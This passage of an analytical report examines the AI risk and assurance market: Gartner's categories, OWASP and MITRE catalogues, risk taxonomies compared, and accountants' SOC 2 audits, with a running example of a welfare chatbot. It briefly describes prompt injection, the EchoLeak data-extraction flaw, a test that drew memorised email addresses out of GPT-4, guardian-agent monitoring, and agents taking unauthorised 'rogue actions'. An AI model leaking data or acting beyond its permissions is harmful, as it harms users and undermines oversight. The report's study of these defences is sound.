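MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. MITRE gets most of its income from government contracts. ATLAS follows the format of MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks, and companies and researchers contribute cases to it. It lists an attacker's successive aims, such as getting access or stealing data, and techniques for achieving each one, with examples from real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. It covers only attacks, so it excludes cases where an AI system gives an applicant a wrong answer to an honest question.

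Google wrote and paid for its Secure AI Framework, which it published in June 2023. A year later, it founded the Coalition for Secure AI with Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. This industry group develops similar guidance. Google's risk map covers an AI system from its training data to the finished application, and includes poisoned data, stolen models, prompt injection and "rogue actions" by agents. For each risk, Google recommends controls and assigns them to the company that makes the model, the company that uses it, or both. This division is useful in contract negotiations, but Google has a stake in how the controls are divided because it makes models.

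These documents increasingly refer to one another. An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps its entries to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's. A company that has organised its security around one framework can adopt another without starting again, but a risk missing from all of them becomes harder to raise.

### From the red team to "automated red teaming"

In American war games during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet side and looked for faults that the planners had missed. Computer security specialists adopted the term for people an organisation pays to break into it by any route that works, including a phone call to the help desk. AI developers later applied it to people who try to make a model produce something harmful.

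By 2026, "red teaming" was also the name of a type of software. OWASP (2026) announced a directory of security products with a section for "AI and Agentic Red Teaming", and NeuralTrust (2026) advertises "automated red teaming" on a platform that also monitors and protects AI applications. Red-teaming software sends a model many hostile prompts and records which succeed.

The software can repeat its tests after every update, which would be far too expensive with people. However, it mostly tries known attacks and variations on them. A human red team at the welfare agency might find that three former workers can still edit the policy folder. A tool that only sends prompts to the chatbot would miss this. If the agency's contract simply requires "red teaming", either would satisfy it, and the software will usually be cheaper.

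"Guardrail" has changed in much the same way. It first meant a barrier beside a road, then limits on AI in general, and then a product a company can buy. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM* offers to "secure the AI workloads with guardrails" using two IBM products. In Abbott's terms, expertise has moved from people into things, and the product gains some of those people's reputation by keeping the old word.

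### A supplier without a category

The influence of industry analysts predates AI. Pollock and Williams (2009), in *Constructing IT Markets*, describe a British city council that was choosing customer relationship management software in 2000 and 2001. Some council staff favoured a young company that the researchers call NewVendor. The council asked Gartner for its opinion of the candidates.

NewVendor was not on the Gartner CRM analyst's list of about 500 vendors. The analyst speculated that its product was a toolkit rather than a finished system, warned that the council would be a guinea pig, and said they would not have taken the risk in the council's place. NewVendor said it had not approached analysts because they had no category for its "integrated framework" approach. Gartner replied that other vendors had made similar claims and that no client had ever asked about this one.

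The council then asked for a fuller briefing. A second Gartner analyst, who specialised in outsourcing, met NewVendor's staff and was impressed. Unlike the first analyst, this one did not compare the company with CRM vendors. The second analyst advised the council not to read too much into NewVendor's absence from the list, and suggested that a young firm would work hard to make an early project succeed.

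As far as Pollock and Williams knew, NewVendor never broke into the British council market, and it later described its product in more conventional terms. The missing category doesn't fully explain this, since NewVendor had no experience with British councils and its local partner had little experience with its software. But because of the list, the council treated an unfamiliar supplier as risky before anybody had examined the product.

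### How analysts draw a market

In later interviews, analysts at Gartner, Forrester and IDC, the three best-known firms, described how they build a category. They begin by framing it, giving an emerging kind of product a name and a boundary. They then assign vendors to the category, and other vendors soon ask to be included. To distinguish between vendors, the analysts choose perhaps 25 criteria, partly for how well the criteria separate them. Finally, they turn the category into a chart, a step researchers call figuring. Gartner's chart, the Magic Quadrant, plots each vendor by its "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision".

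The need to plot vendors on a chart then affects how analysts define the category. One analyst thought a Magic Quadrant worked best with about 15 to 25 vendors. A Forrester analyst with too many vendors to plot decided to split the category in two, then struggled to distinguish the halves because several vendors wanted to be in only one of them. When a market shrinks to about five vendors, analysts tend to drop the category because clients no longer need help choosing.

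The analysts regard this as a service to buyers, who can't read a chart with 200 dots. At one point Gartner was tracking about 300 CRM vendors in 48 categories of its own, but it published charts for only the 16 that clients asked about most. That is a sensible way to limit what buyers have to read, but it also means that a product can lack a public category because buyers aren't asking about it, however good it is.

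### Three categories for AI

Gartner has taken three recent AI categories different distances through this process.

| Step | AI trust, risk and security management (TRiSM) | Guardian agents | AI governance platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Four layers of technology that support a company's policies on AI | AI governance combined with controls that act while an agent is running | Tools that help organisations follow their own policies, regulations and risk frameworks |
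| Allocating | "Representative" vendors in a market guide, February 2025 | "Representative" vendors in a market guide, February 2026 | 13 vendors, out of more than 100 that market such products |
| Discriminating | No ranking | No ranking | Scores for 13 capabilities |
| Figuring | No Magic Quadrant | No Magic Quadrant | Magic Quadrant, June 2026 |

The categories overlap. *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, a page where the vendor Monitaur offers Gartner's research, quotes Gartner as saying that the top two layers of TRiSM, governance and runtime enforcement, were partly merging into a separate market. Guardian agents combine those two layers for one kind of AI. Governance platforms cover the governance layer and, according to Gartner, also enforce policies at runtime.

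The term "guardian agents" came into use before most of the demand for them existed. In June, Gartner (2025) forecast that they would make up 10 to 15 percent of the market for AI agents by 2030. The same announcement included a webinar poll of 147 technology executives, of whom 24 percent had deployed a few AI agents and 4 percent had deployed more than a dozen. Most respondents therefore had no agents yet for these products to guard. Gartner's webinar invitation, *CIOs, Leverage Guardian Agents for Trustworthy and Secure AI*, nevertheless called the products "not merely an option but a necessity" and promised to explain how vendors "must innovate" to supply them.

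ITPro, a trade publication, summed up Gartner's answer to the risks of AI agents in a headline as "just adding more AI agents". Gartner's analysts acknowledge that guardian agents could themselves introduce errors and vulnerabilities, and recommend "metagovernance controls" to watch them, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). Their reasoning is sound, but it also gives companies another product to buy.

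Vendors quickly adopted Gartner's terms. Polygraf AI quotes Gartner's market guide on its website and adds, "that's exactly what we built". Holistic AI, which audited hiring software in New York and Wikipedia in Europe, now has a product called Guardian Agents. It repeats Gartner's advice that organisations need independent guardian agents and says it "couldn't agree more!" Palo Alto Networks' *A Guide to AI TRiSM* presents the older term much as a textbook would, and says it emerged because companies needed a unified framework.

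Vendors also used the Magic Quadrant in their marketing. Truyo announced that it was a Leader. Holistic AI was the only Challenger and called its position "an independent validation" of its platform. Trustible (2026) was not among the 13 ranked vendors but issued a press release about its "Honorable Mention". Truyo's page carries Gartner's standard disclaimer that the firm endorses no vendor and does not advise buyers to choose only the highest-rated ones.

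Thirteen dots is slightly below the preferred range. Gartner, quoted by Holistic AI, explains that few products meet the comprehensive needs of large companies. This is a reasonable test for a buyer who wants one system for everything. But a small company that is very good at finding bias in hiring software, and does nothing else, may have the same trouble as NewVendor.

### Forecasts that make a case

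Gartner publishes forecasts for its product categories, and vendors cite them as evidence of demand. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, forecasts that spending on governance platforms will reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030, which implies growth of about 19 percent a year. In August, Gartner (2026) put the 2026 figure at $275 million and forecast 68 percent growth in 2027. The two forecasts may define the market differently, but a vendor's customers are unlikely to see both.

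The August forecast covers the whole market for "securing AI", which Gartner expects to grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027. Gartner names four segments but puts 48 percent of the spending in both years under "other".

Another forecast has moved between categories. The TRiSM guide predicted that through 2026 at least 80 percent of unauthorised AI transactions would come from violations of a company's own policies rather than from malicious attacks. The guide to guardian agents repeats the prediction with the same percentage, but for "AI agent" transactions and through 2028. Because the percentage stayed the same when the subject and date changed, it looks more like an expert's rule of thumb than a measurement.

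Some predictions define a problem in terms of the product that would solve it. Gartner (2026) forecast in March that by 2030 half of all failures in deploying AI agents would result from insufficient runtime enforcement by AI governance platforms. An agent might fail because its instructions were poor or it was the wrong tool for the job, but describing the failure as a lack of enforcement makes a better platform the solution.

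Gartner's evidence that the platforms work is a survey of 360 organisations, in which those with a platform were 3.4 times more likely to be highly effective at AI governance. But companies that take governance seriously are probably more likely to buy a platform, and also more likely to govern well even without one. Lauren Kornutick, the analyst who presented this result in February and was first-named author on the Magic Quadrant in June, also argued that "point-in-time audits are simply not enough". This is boundary work against auditors, but it is also a fair criticism of examining software once a year when it changes every month.

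### Who pays the analyst

Gartner sells subscriptions to companies that buy technology and to companies that make it. It also runs conferences and charges vendors for the right to distribute its reports. IBM, for example, gives away the Magic Quadrant to readers who fill in a form, so the report helps IBM find customers.

Critics have long suspected that vendors who spend more with Gartner get better coverage. NetScout, a network software maker, made this accusation in a 2014 lawsuit after a disappointing rating in a Gartner Magic Quadrant. Gartner denied it. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020 because it considered the ratings to be opinion, so the case did not settle whether vendors' spending affects them.

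Gartner usually replies that its research is independent and that it works for buyers. When NewVendor criticised its methods, Gartner told the council that 80 to 90 percent of its information came from clients' experience rather than vendors' briefings. If that is right, a vendor would find it hard to buy a good reputation. But relying on clients' experience doesn't help a product that no client has heard of, or people who are affected by a product but are not clients.

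Even honest analysts who take no money for ratings benefit from naming a new product category, because it gives buyers a reason to call them and vendors a reason to seek a briefing. That incentive is grounds for suspicion, but clients limit it by no longer asking about categories that don't help them.

### What the lists fix

Security vendors have a good argument for describing risk as specific attacks. An engineer who reads an entry on excessive permissions knows to remove some of them, while most of the earlier ethics principles give no such clear next step. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* points out that the agent list draws on real incidents, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract data without the user clicking anything. The flaw received a number in the public register of vulnerabilities, and Microsoft fixed it. A company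 whose chatbot is less accurate in Spanish is not obliged to answer for it by any comparable register.

The 2026 OWASP list also advises developers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when they do. This advice goes against the interests of anyone selling a perfect filter. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells access-management software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". The welfare agency could follow much of the advice for free by closing the three old accounts and letting fewer people edit the folder.

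Vendors emphasise the remedies they sell. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches the entries to features of its Prisma AIRS platform. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts OWASP's principle but expects the industry to respond with another gate or approval step in front of the agent. Because an agent never behaves in quite the same way twice, Maccherone would rather put effort into detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes.

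Gartner's categories go beyond attacks to include careless staff and agents that misbehave without an attacker. TechTarget's *Understanding the AI trust, risk and security management market* (2025), a summary of the TRiSM guide, describes malicious attacks as rare. But the standard for acceptable behavior is still the customer's own policy. If the chatbot's contractor allows 5 percent wrong answers overall, a guardian agent could enforce that limit perfectly without ever flagging the 8 percent error rate in Spanish.

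The contractor, the security vendor and Gartner sell to the agency, not to the applicant who lost food assistance. The applicant's loss did not hurt the agency until the newspaper printed the story. If the law made the agency compensate every family it wrongly turned away, the agency would have a reason to ask for a product that finds those families, and analysts would probably soon name a category for such products.

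## Risk taxonomies compared: what recurs and what is missing, 2024–2026

By the time OWASP published its 2026 list, companies, governments, universities and auditors had written dozens of AI risk taxonomies, which are structured lists of kinds of risk. Comparing them shows which dangers most authors include and which they leave out. It doesn't show which dangers are worst, so it helps to compare the lists with records of what developers and outsiders test and what has already gone wrong.

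### One list made from 74

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that breaks existing frameworks into individual risks and classifies them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built it. In April 2024 they searched databases of academic papers and preprints for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. References and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their choices and showed them promising records first, so they could stop well before the end. The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. It has since considered another 122 suggestions and accepted 31, for a total of 74.

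The MIT AI Risk Repository team copied out each risk as its authors described it. According to the team's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, held about 770 risks, and the fourth, in December 2025, held more than 1,700. The exact count is now 1,725. The total depends heavily on how finely each author divides the subject. Nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 new entries, while the nine added in December contributed about 200.

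The researchers classify each risk by cause and by domain. The causal classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it occurs before or after release. The domain classification sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The imaginary welfare chatbot's Spanish errors would count as an unintended harm that an AI system causes after release, in the subdomain "unequal performance across groups". If a former contractor planted a false rule in the policy folder, the cause would be a person acting on purpose, and the subdomain would be attacks on AI systems.

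In MIT's AI risk database, 42 percent of the classified risks are currently attributed to AI systems and 38 percent to people. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* gave figures of 51 and 34 percent for the first version. The figures changed because more documents were added, so the change isn't evidence that people had become more dangerous.

To define the domains, the team started with a broad, widely cited 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. They adapted its six areas and added categories for risks that did not fit, including a seventh domain for failures of the AI system itself and subdomains for security attacks, competition between developers and weak governance. The academic taxonomy is therefore based on an AI developer's list. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework creates a particular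 "lens". A single researcher coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

| Domain | Share of documents that mention it | Most common subdomain | Least common subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness (56%) | AI welfare and rights (3%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Inequality and worse jobs (44%) | Competition between developers or states (21%) |
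| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%) | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%) | Unequal performance across groups (16%) |
| Privacy and security | 67% | Leaking or inferring private information (56%) | Attacks on AI systems (34%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Loss of human agency (34%) | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%) |
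| Misinformation | 47% | False or misleading information (37%) | Damage to the shared information supply (16%) |

The median document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7 percent of the documents.

Some of these shares are less reliable than they look. The coders put each risk in the single subdomain that fitted best, so if a framework only mentions "bias", they probably counted it as unfair discrimination, even if the term was also meant to cover poor service for Spanish speakers. The 74 documents aren't independent either, since three are successive versions of Weidinger and colleagues' work and several other authors appear twice. The team also excluded documents that weren't in English or that dealt with a single industry.

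### Three makers and their materials

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists a control framework, a governance toolkit and an incident tracker among the projects that use its categories, so a risk it omits can also be missing from those projects. Three taxonomies from other organizations show how such omissions arise.

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) built the taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* by reading, line by line, eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They recorded 314 types of risk and grouped them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the same categories to test the safety of models.

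The company documents in AIR 2024 are all rules about what customers may not do with a model, so they list many kinds of misuse, such as writing malware or giving unqualified medical advice. The MIT team found no environmental harm in the taxonomy, probably because usage policies don't cover the electricity developers use for training. AIR 2024 also reflects its sources' politics. Its risks include "subverting state power", which comes from Chinese rules, and Zeng and colleagues say that making companies avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship.

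MLCommons, an industry consortium, created the AILuminate benchmark to test chatbots. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists contributors from Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind, the consultancy Accenture, the European Commission's AI Office and many universities. Some of the companies that helped write the test also make products that are tested with it. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crimes, hate, privacy and specialised advice, and grades the replies. The MIT team coded all of AILuminate's risks as things an AI system does after release. That follows from the method, because replies to prompts don't show how much power the data centre uses or how the developer treats the people who label its data.

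The third taxonomy came from paid audits. Eticas, the consultancy that automated New York's bias ratios, published the latest version in July 2026. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) draws on the firm's work with more than 50 AI systems in 12 sectors, including government chatbots, facial recognition and software that predicts reoffending. It divides risks into 10 categories, 21 groups and 70 subcategories. It splits a risk in two if assessing it takes two different methods, and merges risks that auditors would always test together.

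Galdon Clavell and colleagues admit that this structure is "a residue of practice", and that it is most developed where clients kept hiring them. They compared their taxonomy with NIST's list of 12 risks from generative AI and found that it covers seven directly and four in part. It has no category for the twelfth, intellectual property, because an audit of a system can't settle who owns a copyright. They would rather tell clients to use another framework for that than claim a weak match. They also treat poor governance as a separate risk, and say it is the main cause of failure in real incidents. They may be right, but they give no count of incidents to support the claim, and as auditors they are well placed to see missing paperwork. People who lose their jobs to AI or label its data seldom commission audits, and none of the 10 categories is about them.

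### Two harms in four taxonomies

| Taxonomy | Unfair discrimination | Harm from interacting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | A subdomain, separate from unequal performance | A subdomain: failed coordination, conflict and collusion |
| AIR 2024 | Discrimination on protected characteristics | No equivalent; the nearest is unsafe autonomous operation |
| AILuminate | Hateful replies | No equivalent |
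| Eticas | Worse outcomes for protected groups, including poorer service | A group of risks within the "Agentic AI" category |

All four taxonomies cover discrimination in some form, but an assessor would look for different things under each. A chatbot that politely gives Spanish speakers wrong answers about food assistance could do well on a test for hateful replies. An auditor using the Eticas definition should find the problem, because that definition includes worse service for some groups.

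Slattery and colleagues illustrate multi-agent harm with driving models that had learned either American or Indian conventions for making way for emergency vehicles. Both conventions are meant to clear a path, but together the models blocked traffic in 77.5 percent of scenarios. Testing each model separately could easily miss this.

AILuminate tests one chatbot at a time, so it cannot record such a failure. Only six of the 13 sets of company policies behind AIR 2024 explicitly discussed even a single AI system operating unsafely on its own. Part of the difference is due to timing, since AIR 2024 dates from June 2024 and the Eticas taxonomy from two years later, when companies were using agents widely. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 also predate most of this use. They sensibly recommend supplementing them with newer frameworks for agents, although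 this makes an audit larger.

### Calculating the overlap

The Jaccard index measures how far two lists agree. It is the number of categories they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, or |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. If each list has four categories and they share two, they contain 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 different categories between them, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. It runs from 0, when the lists share nothing, to 1, when they are identical.

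The formula only works if both lists use the same categories, so I rely on the MIT team's coding, which sorts AIR 2024 and AILuminate into the same seven domains. AIR 2024 includes risks in five of them, and AILuminate includes risks in the same five plus misinformation. The overlap is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, which makes the two taxonomies look nearly interchangeable.

The agreement shrinks when the categories are finer. The MIT team also coded version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, an earlier release. Version 0.5 and AIR 2024 together cover seven domains and share four of them, an overlap of 0.57. AIR 2024 covers 11 subdomains and version 0.5 covers six, but they share only three: toxic content, influence at scale, and cyberattacks and weapons. That is three of 14 distinct subdomains, an overlap of 0.21. The same comparison can therefore be used to show that the field is converging or to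 sell a unifying framework, depending on whether domains or subdomains are cited.

Categories are also hard to match across taxonomies. Psychologists have long warned against assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and Slattery and colleagues find the same problem with AI. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens. "Governance" means an organisation's lack of accountability in the Eticas taxonomy but failed regulation and oversight in the MIT one, so Eticas reasonably records no match between them. Eticas also records no match in the MIT repository for its agent risks category, though both taxonomies describe failures that cascade from one agent to another. This looks like a mistake, and correcting it would raise the recorded overlap without changing either taxonomy.

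### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors met a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Agencies often give the same company very different scores. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) translates the agencies' methods into common categories and divides the disagreement into scope, measurement and weight. *ESG Measurement and Impact* (Berg, 2022) defines scope as which attributes a rating includes, measurement as how the agency measures each one, and weight as how it combines the results. Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the divergence, scope for 38 percent and weight for 6 percent.

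The welfare chatbot could produce all three kinds of disagreement.

- **Scope:** One assessor includes answers in Spanish and another tests only English.
- **Measurement:** One assessor checks the Spanish answers by hand and finds 8 percent wrong. Another counts complaints and finds almost none, because applicants rarely know that an answer was wrong.
- **Weight:** Two assessors accept error rates of 3 percent in English and 8 percent in Spanish. The first weights them by the number of answers and gets 4 percent. The second gives the languages equal weight and gets 5.5 percent, which is over the contract's 5 percent limit.

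AI risk taxonomies mostly show disagreement about which risks to include, because they contain little more than lists of risks. The MIT repository, for example, doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. Questions about how to measure and weigh risks arise once someone builds a test for a category and uses the results to assign a grade.

Eticas gives one full example of this, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the model's prompt and then tried to make it reveal them. It revealed none when they asked directly, 51 percent after they showed it one example of an address being disclosed, and 84 percent after three examples. An auditor who ran only the easiest test would report no leak. Eticas grades on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. The average of the three rates, 45 percent, would hide how quickly the leak rate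 rose. The same leak rate can also receive a different severity depending on where the data came from. Eticas's highest severity starts at 30 percent when the model memorised the data in training, but at 60 percent when a user supplied it, because the user then has some idea of the exposure.

Eticas publishes 32 of its 70 subcategories for anyone to use but keeps nearly all its tests and thresholds private. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe this as open infrastructure, and argue that audits by different firms become comparable "at the conceptual level" if they use the same names. They dismiss a taxonomy that nobody can turn into a test as a glossary. By that standard, which is fair, most of the public Eticas taxonomy is also a glossary to a rival auditor without the thresholds. If AI assessments behave like ESG ratings, agreeing on names would resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement,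 while measurement, the larger part, would stay under private control. The ESG percentages may not hold for AI, but Desai and colleagues found that bias benchmarks often rank the same models differently, which suggests that measurement is a serious problem here as well.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave the company in particular categories. AI assessors could do the same with a developer they admire, even if they shared a taxonomy.

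Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. Galdon Clavell and colleagues likewise want several AI frameworks to coexist, since researchers, developers and auditors need different things from them. A buyer can still ask an assessor to publish the method along with the grade, which would make grades easier to compare without forcing everyone to use the same test.

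### What developers and outsiders report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines which harms people evaluate in practice. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The paper scores each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand what the evaluators did.

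Developers' evaluations scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' scored 2.64. Part of this gap is probably due to sampling, because the researchers searched for outside papers that evaluated each subject, whereas a developer's report scored 0 on any subject it left out. The scores also measure an evaluation's detail rather than its quality. The developers' low scores are still informative on their own, and on some subjects they have fallen. Environmental reporting averaged 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta evaluated bias in detail for its early Llama models but only mentioned it vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The bias trend is less steady, since the average across developers recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

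The researchers also interviewed 10 people from organisations that develop models. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. Toxic content gets more attention, partly because companies worry about their reputations and already have a place for it in their risk management. One interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or regulation requires them. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the interviewees' accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

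A risk that is listed often is not necessarily one that people take seriously. Environmental harm appears in 38 percent of the MIT documents and attacks on AI systems in 34 percent, yet an industry sells protection against attacks, while developers have nearly stopped reporting their environmental impact. Zeng and colleagues similarly caution that the number of risk categories a company's policies cover does not measure its work on safety. DeepSeek's policies covered the most categories in their study, but DeepSeek was also the only company serving the EU, the US and China.

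### Lists and incidents

Incident records provide another check on the taxonomies. Fewer MIT documents mention misinformation than any other domain, yet it ranked near the top of the incidents OWASP collected for its 2026 list. This suggests that taxonomy writers may underrate the risk of ordinary wrong answers because they seem less alarming than weapons or cyberattacks.

Two of the frameworks that the MIT team added in December 2025 were built from incidents. Li and colleagues classified 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie of MITRE analysed 135 incidents involving chatbots. The MIT team found risks from all seven of its domains in the first framework but only five in the second, which had none from malicious misuse or from socioeconomic and environmental harm. Frameworks built from incidents still depend on which incidents researchers choose to study.

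Incident records also have gaps. The applicant the chatbot wrongly turned away would not appear in any database until the newspaper ran the story. These databases also don't help assess the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet, such as an engineered pandemic.

Researchers are starting to combine these sources. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool for exploring listed risks, recorded incidents and governance documents together. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a related project with the MIT team that sorted more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents by the risks they cover. A category with many incidents and few rules would deserve a closer look, though a rule can mention a risk without doing much about it.

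### When a missing risk is someone else's job

A gap in one list may reflect a sensible division of labour, since it would be wasteful for every group to test for everything. Zeng and colleagues left out developers' frameworks for dangerous capabilities because they wanted to study uses that companies prohibit. Reuel and colleagues set aside tests by METR and Britain's AI Security Institute on subjects such as biological weapons. OWASP's list for agents is not among the MIT team's 74 documents, so the 7 percent figure for multi-agent risks leaves out some of the people working on them.

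This defence works if another group has the necessary information and a reason to use it. Outsiders can run their own bias tests on a publicly available model, and the study by Reuel and colleagues found that many had. Energy use is harder for outsiders to assess because they need to know how much computing a developer used and where. One interviewee complained that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center".

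The defence fails for the people who label data and moderate content. Only about 15 of the 186 developers' reports mentioned these workers' conditions, and outsiders published almost nothing about them either. An outside evaluator can't learn from a model's answers how many people the developer hired, in which countries, or what it paid them. The developer knows, or could ask its contractors. Publishing those figures is unlikely to sell more subscriptions, so developers will probably keep them private until a law requires their release.

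## Accountants, certifiers and insurers enter the market, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, accountants and insurers offered to judge AI systems. A large part of their case for being trusted is that they face consequences for their mistakes, while an organisation that leaves a risk out of its taxonomy usually faces none. An accountant who signs a careless opinion can be sued or lose a licence, and an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay the claims.

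In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC were developing services to tell clients which AI products they could rely on. *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025), a summary on the trade website Consultancy.uk, describes PwC's British firm as about to launch its service. Marc Bena, PwC's chief technology officer for audit, said the firm already assessed some clients' AI tools, including by checking chatbots for accuracy and bias. The four firms had sold clients advice on responsible AI for years. Assurance also serves outsiders, such as the client's customers, who can't inspect the system themselves.

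### The accountants' case

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and its Canadian counterpart made the case for accountants as providers of AI assurance in a joint report. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, they point out that people use "AI audit" and "AI assurance" for many different services, and that technology consultancies and companies' own audit teams may not follow accountants' standards. This argument helps to keep rivals out, which Gieryn identified as one use of boundary work. It is slightly awkward for the largest accounting firms because they are also large technology consultancies.

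The standards offer real protection. An accountant who gives assurance must be independent of the client, gather enough evidence to support a conclusion, and state that conclusion in a report. In the US, another firm periodically reviews the quality of this work, and people who relied on a negligent report may be able to sue. Accountants who use AI are just as responsible for their work. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, reminded firms that "the human auditor is always accountable".

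Accountants are weakest in technical knowledge of AI models. The two institutes concede that a team led by an accountant may need to bring in data scientists or AI engineers. This doesn't disqualify accountants, who already use outside specialists such as actuaries for pension costs, but the accountant in charge still has to know what to ask the specialists.

That knowledge matters before testing begins, because qualities such as fairness and explainability have no accepted criteria. The institutes suggest that the organisation responsible for the system, or whoever commissions the work, could select criteria, which should be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable. The contractor behind the imaginary welfare chatbot might choose its limit of 5 percent wrong answers overall, which meets every requirement except completeness. An accountant who knows that language models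 often do worse outside English would object that an overall limit can hide a higher error rate in other languages. Without that knowledge, an accountant could test the chatbot carefully and still sign a clean report.

The institutes also worry that evidence from one date may not hold on another, because AI systems change. They suggest a report could cover a longer period, perhaps six months or a year. The contractor could replace its language model several times in a year, and the accountant would need to test each version or explain why one test was enough.

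Alkan, a journalist writing for the accountancy body ACCA, reports that the German standard-setter IDW has issued PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems, along with guidance on the EU AI Act. Around 60 percent of German audit firms have an AI competence centre. With a shared standard, firms don't each have to invent their own procedure, and readers have some idea of what the auditor did. But procedure was the part of the work accountants already knew best, and someone still has to decide how often a system such as a benefits chatbot may be wrong.

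Alkan warns against confusing accountants' use of AI to audit accounts with their first efforts to audit the AI that clients use. The use of AI in auditing is much further along. EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, and in April 2026 the firm gave part of that work to AI agents. EY will learn a lot about managing AI from this work, but very little about whether another organization's chatbot serves Spanish speakers properly.

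Alkan argues that companies' governance of AI is not keeping up with their use of it, and cites a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders. Of these leaders, 78 percent lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Some of them may still have expected to pass. Grant Thornton also sells advice, so it could benefit from the finding.

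### What a SOC 2 report covers

Many American technology suppliers already pay accountants for a SOC 2 report, which describes the supplier's controls over its systems and customer data and gives the accountant's opinion of them. Large companies often ask for one before they buy software. Only a licensed accounting firm can do the work, as Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*.

The AICPA's criteria for these reports cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether a system does its work completely and accurately. Every report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add the others. The supplier also describes its own system and lists its controls. In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over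 a period, usually several months.

The criteria date from 2017, before companies sold products built on large language models, but they are general enough for auditors to extend to these products. At the welfare agency, an auditor could use the access criteria to ask who can edit the policy folder, and the change criterion to ask who approves a new language model. Both are good questions, and asking the first would probably reveal the three old accounts.

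Accuracy is harder to audit. Payroll software should produce the same figure every time from the same hours and pay rate, so an auditor can recalculate a sample. A chatbot may answer the same question in several ways, and someone who knows the benefit rules has to decide which answers are right. The auditor can more easily check that the contractor runs a monthly accuracy test and that a manager signs the result. The contractor could also leave processing integrity out of the report.

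The criteria also don't mention prompt injection or agents that take unauthorised actions. A supplier can add controls against both, and the accountant can test them. A buyer who knows only that the supplier "has SOC 2" can't tell whether those controls exist or were tested.

### A certificate for AI agents

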